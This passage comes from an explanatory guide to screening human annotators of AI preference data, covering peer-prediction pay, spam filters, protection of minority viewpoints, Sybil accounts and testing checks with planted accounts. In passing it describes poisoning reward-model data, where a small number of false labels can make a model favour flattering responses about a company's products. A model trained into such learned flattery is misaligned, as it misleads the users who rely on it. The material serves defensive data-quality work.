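Random assignment also limits copying. In a group of ten friends on this platform, only about 4% of each person's comparisons would also go to another member of the group. Shuffling the order of the comparisons and which response appears on the left makes even those harder to copy.

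The disadvantage of random assignment is that it removes the overlap between annotators that detection needs. If the platform has 10,000 comparisons and each annotator labels 50, two annotators share only 0.25 comparisons on average.

A sensible compromise is to assign most work at random but send the same 30 comparisons, mixed in with ordinary work, to accounts that are linked by some other record. If two independent annotators each disagree with the majority on six of the 30, and their disagreements are equally likely to fall on any of the comparisons, five or more of those disagreements will be shared only about once in 4,100 times.

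### Paying for informative agreement

A collector can also try to make honest judgment the most profitable choice. Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers compare with other people's, without an answer key. Paying for simple agreement would reward anyone who guesses the popular answer, so most schemes include a deduction. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes one in which an annotator earns a bonus for agreeing with another, randomly chosen annotator on a shared task, minus a penalty equal to the rate at which their answers to other tasks would match anyway. Two people who always click left agree on everything, so their bonus and penalty cancel out.

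This correction assumes that all tasks are alike before anyone answers them, which is not true of comparisons. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this pattern to set payments for comparisons, including those used to train language models.

Suppose Ana compares responses A and B and prefers A. The collector looks up how one colleague compared a third response, C, with B, and how another compared C with A. If Ana's choice reflects what people generally like, C should beat B more often than it beats A. Ana gains 2 points if the colleagues preferred C to B and A to C, loses 2 if they preferred B to C and C to A, and gets nothing otherwise. If everyone clicks at random, the average payment is zero.

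Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting pays best if everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other stable arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more, though one in which everyone reverses their answers pays the same. In tests on people's sushi rankings, honest reporting still earned more, although the data did not fully fit the theory. The payment rule needs comparisons that link three responses, and adding these can increase the number of comparisons by up to six times.

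The proof assumes that annotators base their answers only on their own judgments. A group can instead agree to use a feature everyone can see, for example by always choosing the longer response. Length gives a perfectly consistent ranking, and if everyone uses it, the average payment is 0.67 points per comparison. Honest annotators earn less because they disagree with each other. If three responses have Bradley-Terry scores half a point apart, honest annotators earn an average of 0.11 points per comparison.

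If only some annotators choose by length, their payment depends on how often the collector compares them with each other. When length is unrelated to annotators' actual preferences, choosing by length pays better than answering honestly once the group makes up about one in seven of the colleagues its members are compared with. Group members also save time by not reading the responses. Drawing colleagues at random from a large workforce therefore protects the scheme against small groups, but not against a habit that many annotators share.

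The scoring can also penalize honest annotators whose preferences are in the minority. Suppose response C falls halfway between the boiler emails in popularity. Someone who prefers the blunt email but knows that most people like the polite one loses 0.49 points on average by voting honestly and gains 0.49 by voting for the polite one. The proof assumes that annotators don't know beforehand which response is more popular, which rules out this case.

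Newer work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes a method in which people give rankings and are paid for agreement on pairs within them. It allows annotators to differ from each other in ways that Chen and colleagues' model does not. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, question another common assumption, that people start with a yes-or-no impression. In practice they have a richer impression and choose a threshold for turning it into an answer, and a payment scheme may affect where they set it.

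The best experimental evidence comes from an older kind of peer prediction. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which kind. Players in the same game drew from the same unknown mixture, so one player's sweet was a clue to the others'. The players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier reports.

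| Payment rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Matching reports pay $1.50 for one sweet and $1.20 for the other | About 46% of games ended with everyone reporting the better-paid sweet, and about 5% with everyone honest |
| Matching reports pay $1.50 for either sweet | 36% ended with everyone reporting the more common sweet, and under 4% with everyone honest |
| Two rules designed to discourage identical reports | No game settled on honesty |
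| A flat $0.90 per round, playing alone | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the first version, honest players could expect to earn $0.91 per round, so agreeing to report the same sweet paid much better. Under the last two peer-prediction rules, players mostly stopped giving identical reports, but many experimented or answered almost at random.

Coordination was easier in the game than in most annotation work, because the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw each other's reports. Honesty also took no effort, whereas an honest annotator has to read two responses, so flat pay would probably do worse in real annotation than it did here. Gao and colleagues think that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic answers, and may do harm where the effort is similar. A collector who tries it should keep each annotator's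 peers secret, change them often, and not publish running totals of the answers.

If all the workers collude, no payment rule based only on their labels can expose them. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, therefore add an expensive source of trusted labels, such as an expert. A learning algorithm sets each worker's pay from their estimated accuracy. It requests trusted labels when it is about to give the lowest pay to a large share of the workforce, which the researchers treat as a sign of uncertainty. Its training also gives extra weight to sudden jumps in estimated accuracy, because workers who start to coordinate can appear perfectly accurate.

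## Keeping honest minority viewpoints

Agreement scores, group tests and payments for agreement can all penalise annotators for disagreeing with the majority. As with gold questions, the overall false rejection rate can be low even when a large share of the annotators who hold a particular viewpoint are wrongly rejected.

Suppose 1,000 annotators each label 40 comparisons. 850 of them share the majority's tastes and match the consensus 85% of the time. Another 100 are honest minority annotators, who match it 65% of the time. The last 50 click at random and match it half the time. The collector removes anyone who matches the consensus on fewer than 28 comparisons. If p is an annotator's chance of matching on each one, then

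P(removed) = the sum, for k from 0 to 27, of C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k)

| Annotators | Number | Chance of removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 850 | 0.43% | 3.7 | 846.3 |
| Honest minority | 100 | 68.6% | 68.6 | 31.4 |
| Random clickers | 50 | 99.2% | 49.6 | 0.4 |

The rule removes nearly all the clickers, but about 72 of the 122 people it removes are honest, and 69 of those 72 belong to the minority. The false rejection rate is 7.6% for all honest annotators, 0.4% for the majority and 69% for the minority. The minority's share of the honest annotators falls from 10.5% to 3.6%.

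A lower threshold spares more of the minority but lets more clickers through:

| Matches required out of 40 | Majority removed (of 850) | Minority removed (of 100) | Clickers removed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 20 | 43 |
| 26 | 0 | 43 | 48 |
| 28 | 4 | 69 | 50 |
| 30 | 25 | 88 | 50 |

Collecting more labels makes the problem worse if the collector keeps requiring 70% agreement. With 200 comparisons and a threshold of 140 matches, the rule would remove about 92% of the minority annotators, because more comparisons give a more precise estimate of how often they disagree. But the extra comparisons also let the collector lower the threshold. Requiring 115 matches out of 200 would remove about 49 of the 50 clickers and only one of the 100 minority annotators. No threshold would separate the two groups if the minority, like the clickers, matched the consensus only half the time.

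Random clickers are also the easiest spammers to catch this way. A spammer who always picks the longer response and matches the consensus 70% of the time would have a 58% chance of passing the original rule, compared with 31% for an honest minority annotator.

### What common filters do to real data

Fleisig and colleagues tested several filters on two datasets. In DICES-350, 19 of the 123 annotators were spammers. In a survey that asked 207 Mechanical Turk workers 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork, 40 of the workers were spammers.

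The researchers ranked annotators in four ways and removed more and more people from the bottom of each ranking:

- MACE ranked them by its estimate of how often each person was trying.
- CrowdTruth multiplied each person's agreement with other workers by their agreement with the combined label, giving ambiguous items less weight.
- Cohen's kappa measured each person's average agreement with every other annotator, corrected for chance.
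- A random ranking served as a baseline.

Removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES-350 annotators correctly, because 104 of the 123 are not spammers. MACE and Cohen's kappa were more accurate than this when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, but CrowdTruth soon became less accurate. On the Mechanical Turk survey, removing nobody is correct for 81% of people, and none of the filters ever did better.

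Fleisig and colleagues also compared the remaining annotators' average answers with those of the known non-spammers. With every method, the averages moved further apart once the filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators. Filtering usually made the answers less varied too, and CrowdTruth had the largest effect. The researchers therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels.

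That limit leaves most of the spam in the data. In DICES-350, 5% is six people, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 of the 19 spammers. In the survey, 5% is ten people, so at least 30 of the 40 spammers would remain. A collector with this much spam needs evidence other than the labels. Fleisig and colleagues suggest time spent on the task, past acceptance rates and test questions with clear answers.

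The filters did poorly partly because they look for random answers, whereas the real spammers who stood out gave unusually fixed ones. The researchers tested this with two kinds of artificial spammer. All three filters worked well on spammers who answered at random. CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa failed in both datasets on spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where they looked competent because most questions had the same most common answer. Testing a filter only on simulated random clickers will therefore overstate how well it works.

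These results come from only two datasets, neither containing comparisons, and the people who identified the spammers may have made mistakes. When annotators compare two responses, shuffling the sides lets an agreement filter catch those who always click left. Habits that often lead to the popular answer, such as choosing the longer response, are harder to catch.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

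Repeating questions seems like a fairer test, because someone who consistently prefers blunt emails should pass as easily as someone who consistently prefers polite ones.

Even careful people are not very consistent, though. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own label 74% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. Two different people agreed 67% of the time, so on these items people disagreed with each other only slightly more often than with themselves. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones.

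Suppose the collector in the first example instead repeats 20 comparisons and removes anyone who gives the same answer fewer than 13 times. If all honest annotators repeat themselves 74% of the time, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Majority removed | Minority removed | Clickers removed | Minority's share of honest annotators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the consensus on 28 of 40 | 4 | 69 | 50 | 3.6% |
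| Match oneself on 13 of 20 | 104 | 12 | 43 | 10.5% |

The second rule removes 116 honest people instead of 72 and catches fewer clickers, but it keeps the balance of opinion. A collector can replace lost annotators more easily than a lost point of view. The rule's main weakness is that it misses spammers with fixed habits, like the ones who stood out in Fleisig and colleagues' data.

The two measures could be combined, so that someone who disagrees with others but is consistent would count as a sincere dissenter, and someone who disagrees and is inconsistent would count as careless or confused. A small study by Abercrombie and colleagues gives no support for judging people this way. They proposed a similar scheme for sorting items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Two researchers who sorted the items by reading them often disagreed, and their final categories did not explain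 the measured levels of agreement.

In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) test annotators' consistency without repeating questions. They show a language model ten of an annotator's labels and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they treat the annotator as inconsistent and remove them. This method is meant to keep people with unusual but coherent views, such as annotators from the smaller side in a war who disagree with everyone else about who is winning.

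On two datasets of offensive comments, their preferred setting removed about 30% and 45% of the annotators, far above the 5% at which the filters in Fleisig and colleagues' tests began to distort the data. Democrats generally had the highest retention rates. They may have been more consistent, or their views may have been easier for the language model to predict. In the second case, the method would remove people whose views are rare in the model's training data, even if they hold those views consistently.

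Dutta and colleagues report that the model predicted each political group's labels better with the filtering than with no filtering or with CrowdTruth's. But they used the same language model to choose whom to remove and to measure the improvement. Removing people whose labels a model predicts poorly tends to make the remaining labels easier for it to predict, whether or not those people were careless.

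### Why a consistency filter is not neutral

The clearest evidence that consistency is related to opinion comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed many verdicts on harmfulness. Their data came from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so verdicts probably flip more easily than they would in an ordinary dataset.

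These annotators never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random groups of the same person's ratings

A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio of 1 means their ratings vary as much within a theme as they would in a random group of prompts.

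The researchers then split the annotators at the median consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy, and a chatbot trained on it might refuse more borderline requests.

To test how filtering by consistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The paper's figure of 18.6% seems to combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, filtering for consistent annotators changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

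The measure may also mistake careful judgment for inconsistency. Suppose every theme has the same mix of mild and dangerous prompts. An annotator who rates each prompt only by how dangerous it is would have a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random. An annotator who gives 95 to every self-harm prompt and 40 to every privacy prompt would have a ratio near zero. Li and colleagues generated their prompts as graded variants, from harmless to clearly harmful, so many themes probably contain such a mix. The filter may therefore favour people who react to the topic over people who read the details. This might also explain part of the 13-point gap, if people who react to the topic rate harmless questions about self-harm as dangerous.

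Some of the inconsistency is certainly real. In PRISM, another dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times. It is hard to see what opinion would explain all three ratings. Exact repeats like this are much better evidence of inconsistency than variation within a theme, and collectors can plan for them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

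They also found that age, gender, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. So a filter based on consistency probably doesn't remove one demographic group much more than another. But it can still remove an opinion, because people who share a view of what counts as harmful may come from every group.

Nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues call an open question. Related experiments suggest that the effect could be hard to see. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data with some of the preferences reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the model had learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most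 of it intact. Filtering is most likely to change the verdict in borderline cases, so a few changes there could matter a lot.

### Estimating a separate answer for each group

Another approach is to stop assuming that each comparison has one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE to estimate a separate true answer for each group of annotators while still allowing for spam. The model assumes that annotators give their group's answer whenever they are trying.

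Suppose five people compare the boiler emails. Three from a large group choose the polite email, and two from a small group choose the blunt one. MACE would probably treat "polite" as the true answer and rate the other two people as less reliable. NUTMEG checks whether each person agrees with the rest of their own group.

If the two people in the small group each spam 20% of the time, choosing at random when they do, each gives their group's answer with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. One vote for the blunt email then gives odds of 9 to 1 that the small group prefers it, and two votes give 81 to 1. If one of the two people spams 80% of the time, that person's vote gives odds of only 1.5 to 1, and the combined odds fall to 13.5 to 1. The model estimates each person's spamming rate from how often they match their own group on other comparisons.

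Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in the smaller of two groups, and 500 items, each with two possible answers and five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene, MACE and other standard methods got more of the smaller group's answers wrong, while NUTMEG remained accurate for both groups. NUTMEG was also better at recognising spam. The correlation between its estimates of annotators' reliability and their true reliability was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

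The main difficulty is getting enough labels from a small group. In simulations where annotators spammed 10% of the time on average and the groups disagreed on 20% of items, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover 92% of the answers of a group that made up 30% of the annotators. For a group that made up 10%, more than 15 labels per item would have been necessary. Random assignment explains much of this, because many items never reach anyone in the smaller group:

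| Group's share of annotators | Items with no label from the group, at 5 labels per item | At 15 labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 59% | 21% |

A collector who assigns work at random needs 30 labels per item to get an average of three from a group that makes up 10% of the annotators. Reserving three places on each item for members of that group would take far fewer labels, and Ivey and colleagues also recommend ensuring that every group has enough coverage. But reserving places gives up some of the protection of random assignment. An attacker needs more than 150 accounts to outnumber 150 honest annotators, but only 16 to outnumber a group of 15 if the accounts can claim to belong to it, which is easy when annotators report their own age or nationality.

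Reserved places also make the fake accounts more effective. If 16 of them join a group of 15, and each item has three places for that group, the fake accounts will fill most of those places on slightly more than half of the items. The simulations included only spammers who answered at random, so they do not show how NUTMEG performs under this kind of attack.

The model also requires each annotator's group as input, and the groups have to correspond to differences of opinion. Demographic groups may not do this well. In Li and colleagues' data, demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, while prompt content explained 27%. When Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data, NUTMEG's labels helped the classifiers predict how different groups judged politeness. For offensiveness, they found no significant difference between NUTMEG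 and the alternatives, and they suspect this is because opinions did not vary much by group.

NUTMEG has the same problem as MACE on pairs like the boiler emails, so it would count some honest annotators as spammers within their own group.

A collector could form groups from the labels themselves instead of from demographics, which Ivey and colleagues suggest but did not test. The collector would not have to ask personal questions, and the groups might reflect differences that no demographic category captures. However, fake accounts that vote the same way would also form a group, and the model would treat the attacker's answers as that group's true preferences. Christiano's protocol does not need to identify groups, but it cannot produce one shared reward model.

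### When dissent and attack look the same

Labels alone can't always separate a sincere minority from a disciplined group of attackers. Suppose 100 people on one platform sincerely like blunt emails and choose them 73% of the time. On another platform, an attacker programs 100 accounts to choose blunt emails at random 73% of the time and to vote like everyone else on other subjects. Any given set of labels is as likely on one platform as on the other, so seeing the labels shouldn't change a collector's estimate of the odds of an attack, even if the same accounts supply a million more.

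Tests for copying can still catch careless attackers, but honest annotators can also agree in ways that look suspicious. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), some pairs of annotators consistently interpreted items alike or differently, and the paper treats this as ordinary human variation. A cluster of similar accounts is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough to justify a ban.

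Imitating a minority also limits what the attacker can achieve. One hundred accounts that behave like 100 sincere people move the result only as far as 100 sincere people would. The collector would still be counting opinions that nobody holds, but the damage grows with the number of accounts, so rate limits and account prices still help. The collector needs evidence from outside the labels to find out whether the opinions are real.

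A data collector can check how common a minority view is by inviting a separate random sample of people and counting how many hold it. Suppose 10% of the accounts that signed up on their own prefer blunt emails. If that preference is equally common in the sampled population, about 20 of 200 invited people should share it. The chance of finding five or fewer would be about one in 26,000, so that result would suggest something unusual had happened among the volunteers.

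Comparing a site's votes with those of an invited sample can't show which accounts are fake, and a difference may not prove an attack. A post on a forum for engineers could bring in a hundred sincere people who like blunt emails, all in the same week and through the same link. These people are real but overrepresented, so the collector could give their votes less weight instead of deleting them. The comparison also requires the invited people to come from the population the collector wants to represent, because a panel of office workers may have different tastes from the visitors to a voting site.

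If an identity check shows that the 100 accounts belong to six people, the collector can be fairly sure that it has found Sybil accounts. Even if they belong to 100 different people, those people may be working for somebody or may have rented out their accounts. Refusing the check is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest people also refuse.

Uncontested gold questions show whether dissenters are paying attention. In the first example, minority annotators might match the consensus 65% of the time because they take the opposite side on about 29% of comparisons, where they match it only 15% of the time, and judge the rest like everyone else. If the collector scored them only on 40 uncontested comparisons, the same threshold of 28 would remove about 0.4% of them instead of 69%, and would still remove 99% of the random clickers.

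This is probably the most useful check for protecting annotators with minority views from spam filters, though it doesn't stop disciplined attackers. A wrong answer doesn't show that someone is an attacker, because careless people and honest people having a bad day make the same mistakes.

A collector can ask people to explain their choices. *VariErr NLI* (2024) uses these explanations to separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own. An annotator who later rejects their own explanation has probably made a mistake. Rejection by other annotators is weaker evidence of a mistake, because it can amount to a majority vote against an unusual opinion.

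Explanations are weaker evidence of sincerity. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses. On some trials, Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person praised the swapped response as specific and accurate although it contained factual errors. People's explanations after unnoticed swaps were similar in length and timing to their explanations of real choices.

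A convincing explanation doesn't prove that an annotator made the choice for that reason, or even that they made it at all. Honest people may not know why they prefer something, so a confused explanation doesn't prove bad faith. Attackers can have a chatbot write a hundred different explanations in a few minutes, so varied wording is poor evidence that the annotators are independent.

Reviewers can check some dissenters' explanations without knowing who wrote them. If several dissenters say that the popular response gives the wrong dose of a medicine, an expert can look up the dose. If the dissenters are right, their labels improve the data, whatever their motives. This doesn't work for matters of taste, where "I like short emails" could equally well come from a person or a script.

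If a collector still can't tell who the 100 accounts belong to, it can calculate the results with and without them. Suppose the 850 majority annotators choose the polite boiler email 73% of the time and the 100 accounts choose it 27% of the time. The polite email gets 68% of the votes with those accounts and 73% without them, so it wins either way. Its lead in Bradley-Terry scores is 0.76 with them and 0.99 without them. If the majority chose the polite email only 52% of the time, the email would win without the accounts but lose with them, getting 49% of the votes.

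Further recruitment or expert checks are most useful for comparisons where the winner depends on the disputed labels. Until those results are in, the collector can keep the disputed labels in a separate file, because it can easily leave them out of a training run but may never recover them after deleting them. For a reward model, it should also look at comparisons where the winner stays the same, since a smaller lead can still change how strongly the chatbot learns to prefer one style.

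## Combining the checks and testing them

Every check misses some kinds of bad annotator, so a collector needs several checks, and rules for what to do when one flags somebody. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their own rules, which were nearly opposite.

### Two early policies

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early language model that follows users' instructions. Some prompts dealt with sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted people who would notice when a response could hurt a particular group. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they judged candidates on four criteria:

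- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- agreement with the researchers' rankings of responses
- the quality of the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts
- the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but the final choice was subjective.

Annotators hired from the same vendors without screening agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so there is no sign that screening made the labels more consistent. Screening may still have found people who were better at noticing harm, which this comparison doesn't measure.

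Anthropic's researchers did not filter on agreement, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives two reasons. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also judge its answers well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. They also hoped that diverse data would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset.

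They did screen people in other ways. They began with US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification, then read the conversations of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and banned a few others for very poor work. Each of the 20 or so main workers contributed about 4% of the data on average, so the dataset was probably less diverse than readers might expect of crowdsourced data.

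The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Some of the disagreement surely came from differences in taste, but the workers also often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A few gold questions about broken links could have caught workers making this mistake without penalising those differences.

Neither paper compares a reward model trained on screened annotators with one trained on unscreened ones. OpenAI came closest by splitting its labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. But all five groups had passed the screening. A data collector could add a sixth group, made up of people who failed the screening, and measure how much worse the model predicts their choices.

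### A more recent procedure

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers collected the preferences of 3,603 people in five countries and told them to rely only on their own opinion. The researchers mostly responded to poor work with more guidance, but they removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

Every annotator began with ten practice tasks. About 9% of these were attention tests, in which only one of the four responses had anything to do with the prompt. Annotators who failed two tests were removed. Annotators worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the real work only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its written explanations as medium or high quality.

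The 85% rule for attention tests is fairly loose. If careful people pass 98% of the tests and random clickers pass 25%, a group could contain 18% random clickers and still be allowed to start. Each person saw only about one test during practice, so few of those clickers would have failed twice by then. The written explanations were probably the stronger check. Annotators later had to explain 28% of their choices, and the researchers removed people who kept giving poor explanations, pasted text or seemed to be using AI.

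The language requirement and the software affected who took part before any check had rejected anyone. The explanations had to be in English so that the vendor could audit them, which excluded people who spoke no English. The researchers think this may also have made it harder to recruit less educated people in countries where English is not the main language. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

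### The order of the checks

A reasonable order for a paid workforce is:

1. Decide whether annotators should apply the collector's judgment or report their own.
2. Block duplicate accounts and limit the number of labels per account.
3. Give annotators practice with feedback, then test them with gold questions.
4. Assign comparisons at random, with some planned repeats and overlaps.
5. Look for groups, starting with accounts that share a device or payment details.
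6. Calculate agreement scores, and use them to choose whose work a person should read.
7. Compare the results with and without the doubtful labels before training.

The collector should find duplicate accounts before measuring agreement, because duplicates distort it. A public voting site would have to skip the third step and rely more on the second.

Annotators practice before they are tested because many failures come from misunderstandings. In *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, annotators had to score 80% on a practice test, and those who scored less got more training instead of being removed.

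Collectors should also pay people for taking the tests. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity), surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025, and 53% said they were not paid for qualification tests. A long unpaid test probably turns away people with little spare time, whatever the quality of their work.

### How errors add up

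Suppose three independent checks each wrongly reject 3% of honest annotators, and the collector removes anyone who fails at least one. The share of honest people it loses is

1 − (1 − 0.03)³ = 8.7%

If three independent checks each wrongly reject 10% of good annotators, and failing any one check means removal, 27.1% of good annotators are removed. The collector can reduce this share by removing only annotators who fail at least two checks. The table's figures are based on the assumption that each check catches 60% of bad annotators.

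| Remove people who fail | Honest people lost, at 3% per check | Honest people lost, at 10% per check | Bad annotators caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one check | 8.7% | 27.1% | 94% |
| At least two checks | 0.3% | 2.8% | 65% |
| All three checks | 0.003% | 0.1% | 22% |

These figures assume that the checks are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of honest annotators hold a minority view and fail every check because of it, while the other 90% never fail. Each check still wrongly rejects 10% of honest people, but all three rules now remove the same 10%, all of whom hold the minority view. Three checks that measure agreement with the majority therefore work almost like a single check. It is much better to combine checks that honest people would fail for different reasons, such as gold questions about facts, payment records and tests for copying.

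A rule that flags annotators only when they fail two checks also needs enough data for both. *Auto-Features* (2026) describes a dataset of features mentioned in car adverts. The researchers planned to flag annotators only if they agreed poorly with both an AI model and other annotators. Too few annotators had labelled the same items, so the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then removed two annotators who agreed poorly with the AI model alone, after a manual review showed that they had misread the task.

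Errors also build up over time. A weekly check that wrongly rejects 1% of honest annotators would remove 41% of them within a year.

### Responding to a flag

Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators are bad, and a check flags 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 40 bad annotators and about 48 honest ones, so a flagged annotator is slightly more likely to be honest than bad. A second, independent check with the same rates would flag 32 of those 40 bad annotators but only two or three of the 48 honest ones. An annotator flagged by both checks therefore has about a 93% chance of being bad.

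One flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, and the collector's response should depend on what they have found. This table applies to annotators who are supposed to report their own preferences.

| Finding | What happens to the person | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Too short a record to judge | Nothing | Lower weight |
| Frequent disagreement, but good scores on gold questions | Nothing | Full weight |
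| First failure on gold questions | Warning and more practice | Held until the next test |
| Linked accounts or signs of copying | Normal work and pay during a review | Held for review |
| Proof of duplicate accounts, or repeated failure after a warning | Removal, with reasons and a chance to appeal | Deleted, with some exceptions |

Lowering the weight of everyone who disagrees would partly remove their views from the data. If 100 of 950 honest annotators hold a minority view, halving the weight of their labels reduces their share of the total weight from 10.5% to 5.6%.

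A warning may be enough for a careless annotator, but it reveals to an attacker which behaviour to hide. While reviewing possible attackers, it is safer to let them keep working and hold their labels, so that the labels can't do any damage in the meantime. Workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. At those rates, keeping one person on normal pay for a two-week review costs $870, which is a small expense if the person is honest.

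### Deleting labels and retraining

How many past labels to delete depends on why the collector removed the annotator. If a good annotator became careless in March, the labels from January are probably fine, and old gold-question scores can show roughly when the work got worse. If annotators copied each other, one set of their labels may be worth keeping. If the annotator was a confirmed attacker, the collector should delete all of their labels, because it can't tell which of the ordinary-looking ones were honest.

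Some projects make this decision for each batch of labels. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, inspects a random 20% of every batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected labels are wrong, another annotator redoes the whole batch. In a batch of 100 labels, three errors among the 20 inspected are enough. An annotator who gets 20% of labels wrong would still pass 21% of the time, and one who gets 5% wrong would fail 8% of the time. This check works for labels with right answers, but for matters of taste, inspectors could only look for misread prompts and factual mistakes.

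Deleting labels does not change a reward model that has already learned from them. A leaderboard operator can refit the scores, but a developer may have to retrain the reward model and then the language model. The developer can start by training a second reward model without the deleted labels and comparing the two reward models on trusted labels.

The comparison has to cover the topic the attacker targeted. In the earlier example, 93 false labels out of 100,000 were enough to make flattering responses about a company's products win. Deleting them would hardly affect the reward model's overall accuracy but could reverse its preferences about those products. If it does, the developer should retrain the language model as well.

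The trusted labels should also be independent of the repair. *Auto-Features* replaced the two removed annotators' 30 records with the AI model's own labels. Agreement between people and the AI model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while agreement between people did not change. The rise is weak evidence that the data improved, because adding the model's own labels was almost certain to increase agreement with it.

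### Testing with planted accounts

A collector rarely knows which of its real annotators are bad, so it can't measure how many it misses. It can, however, plant accounts whose behaviour it knows and see what the checks do with them. At least four types are useful:

- **Careless annotators** skim the responses, or always choose the longer one.
- **Coordinated accounts** copy one set of labels with a few changes.
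- **Targeted attackers** label honestly except on one topic.
- **Sincere dissenters** are real people with a known minority preference, who label honestly.

The first three types should fail the checks and the fourth should pass. The dissenters need to be real people, because actors would only imitate the collector's idea of a dissenter. The staff who review flags should not know which accounts are planted. The collector has to keep all the planted labels, except perhaps those from the dissenters, out of the training data.

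If the checks catch all 30 planted attackers of one type, they could still miss almost 10% of such attackers. With a true miss rate of m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰. This falls to 5% when m is 9.5%, so 9.5% is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

| Attackers planted | Attackers missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
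| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

By the same calculation, if the checks reject none of 30 dissenters, they could still wrongly reject almost 10% of people like them.

Testing the checks against coordinated accounts requires planting many more fake accounts, because the checks tend to catch or miss a whole group together. Thirty accounts in three groups of ten are closer to three tests than to 30, and after catching all three groups, the collector can only be confident that the checks miss fewer than 63% of such groups. The collector can easily create more groups by duplicating real annotators' labels in a copy of the dataset, but this only tests the checks on labels, not those on devices or payments.

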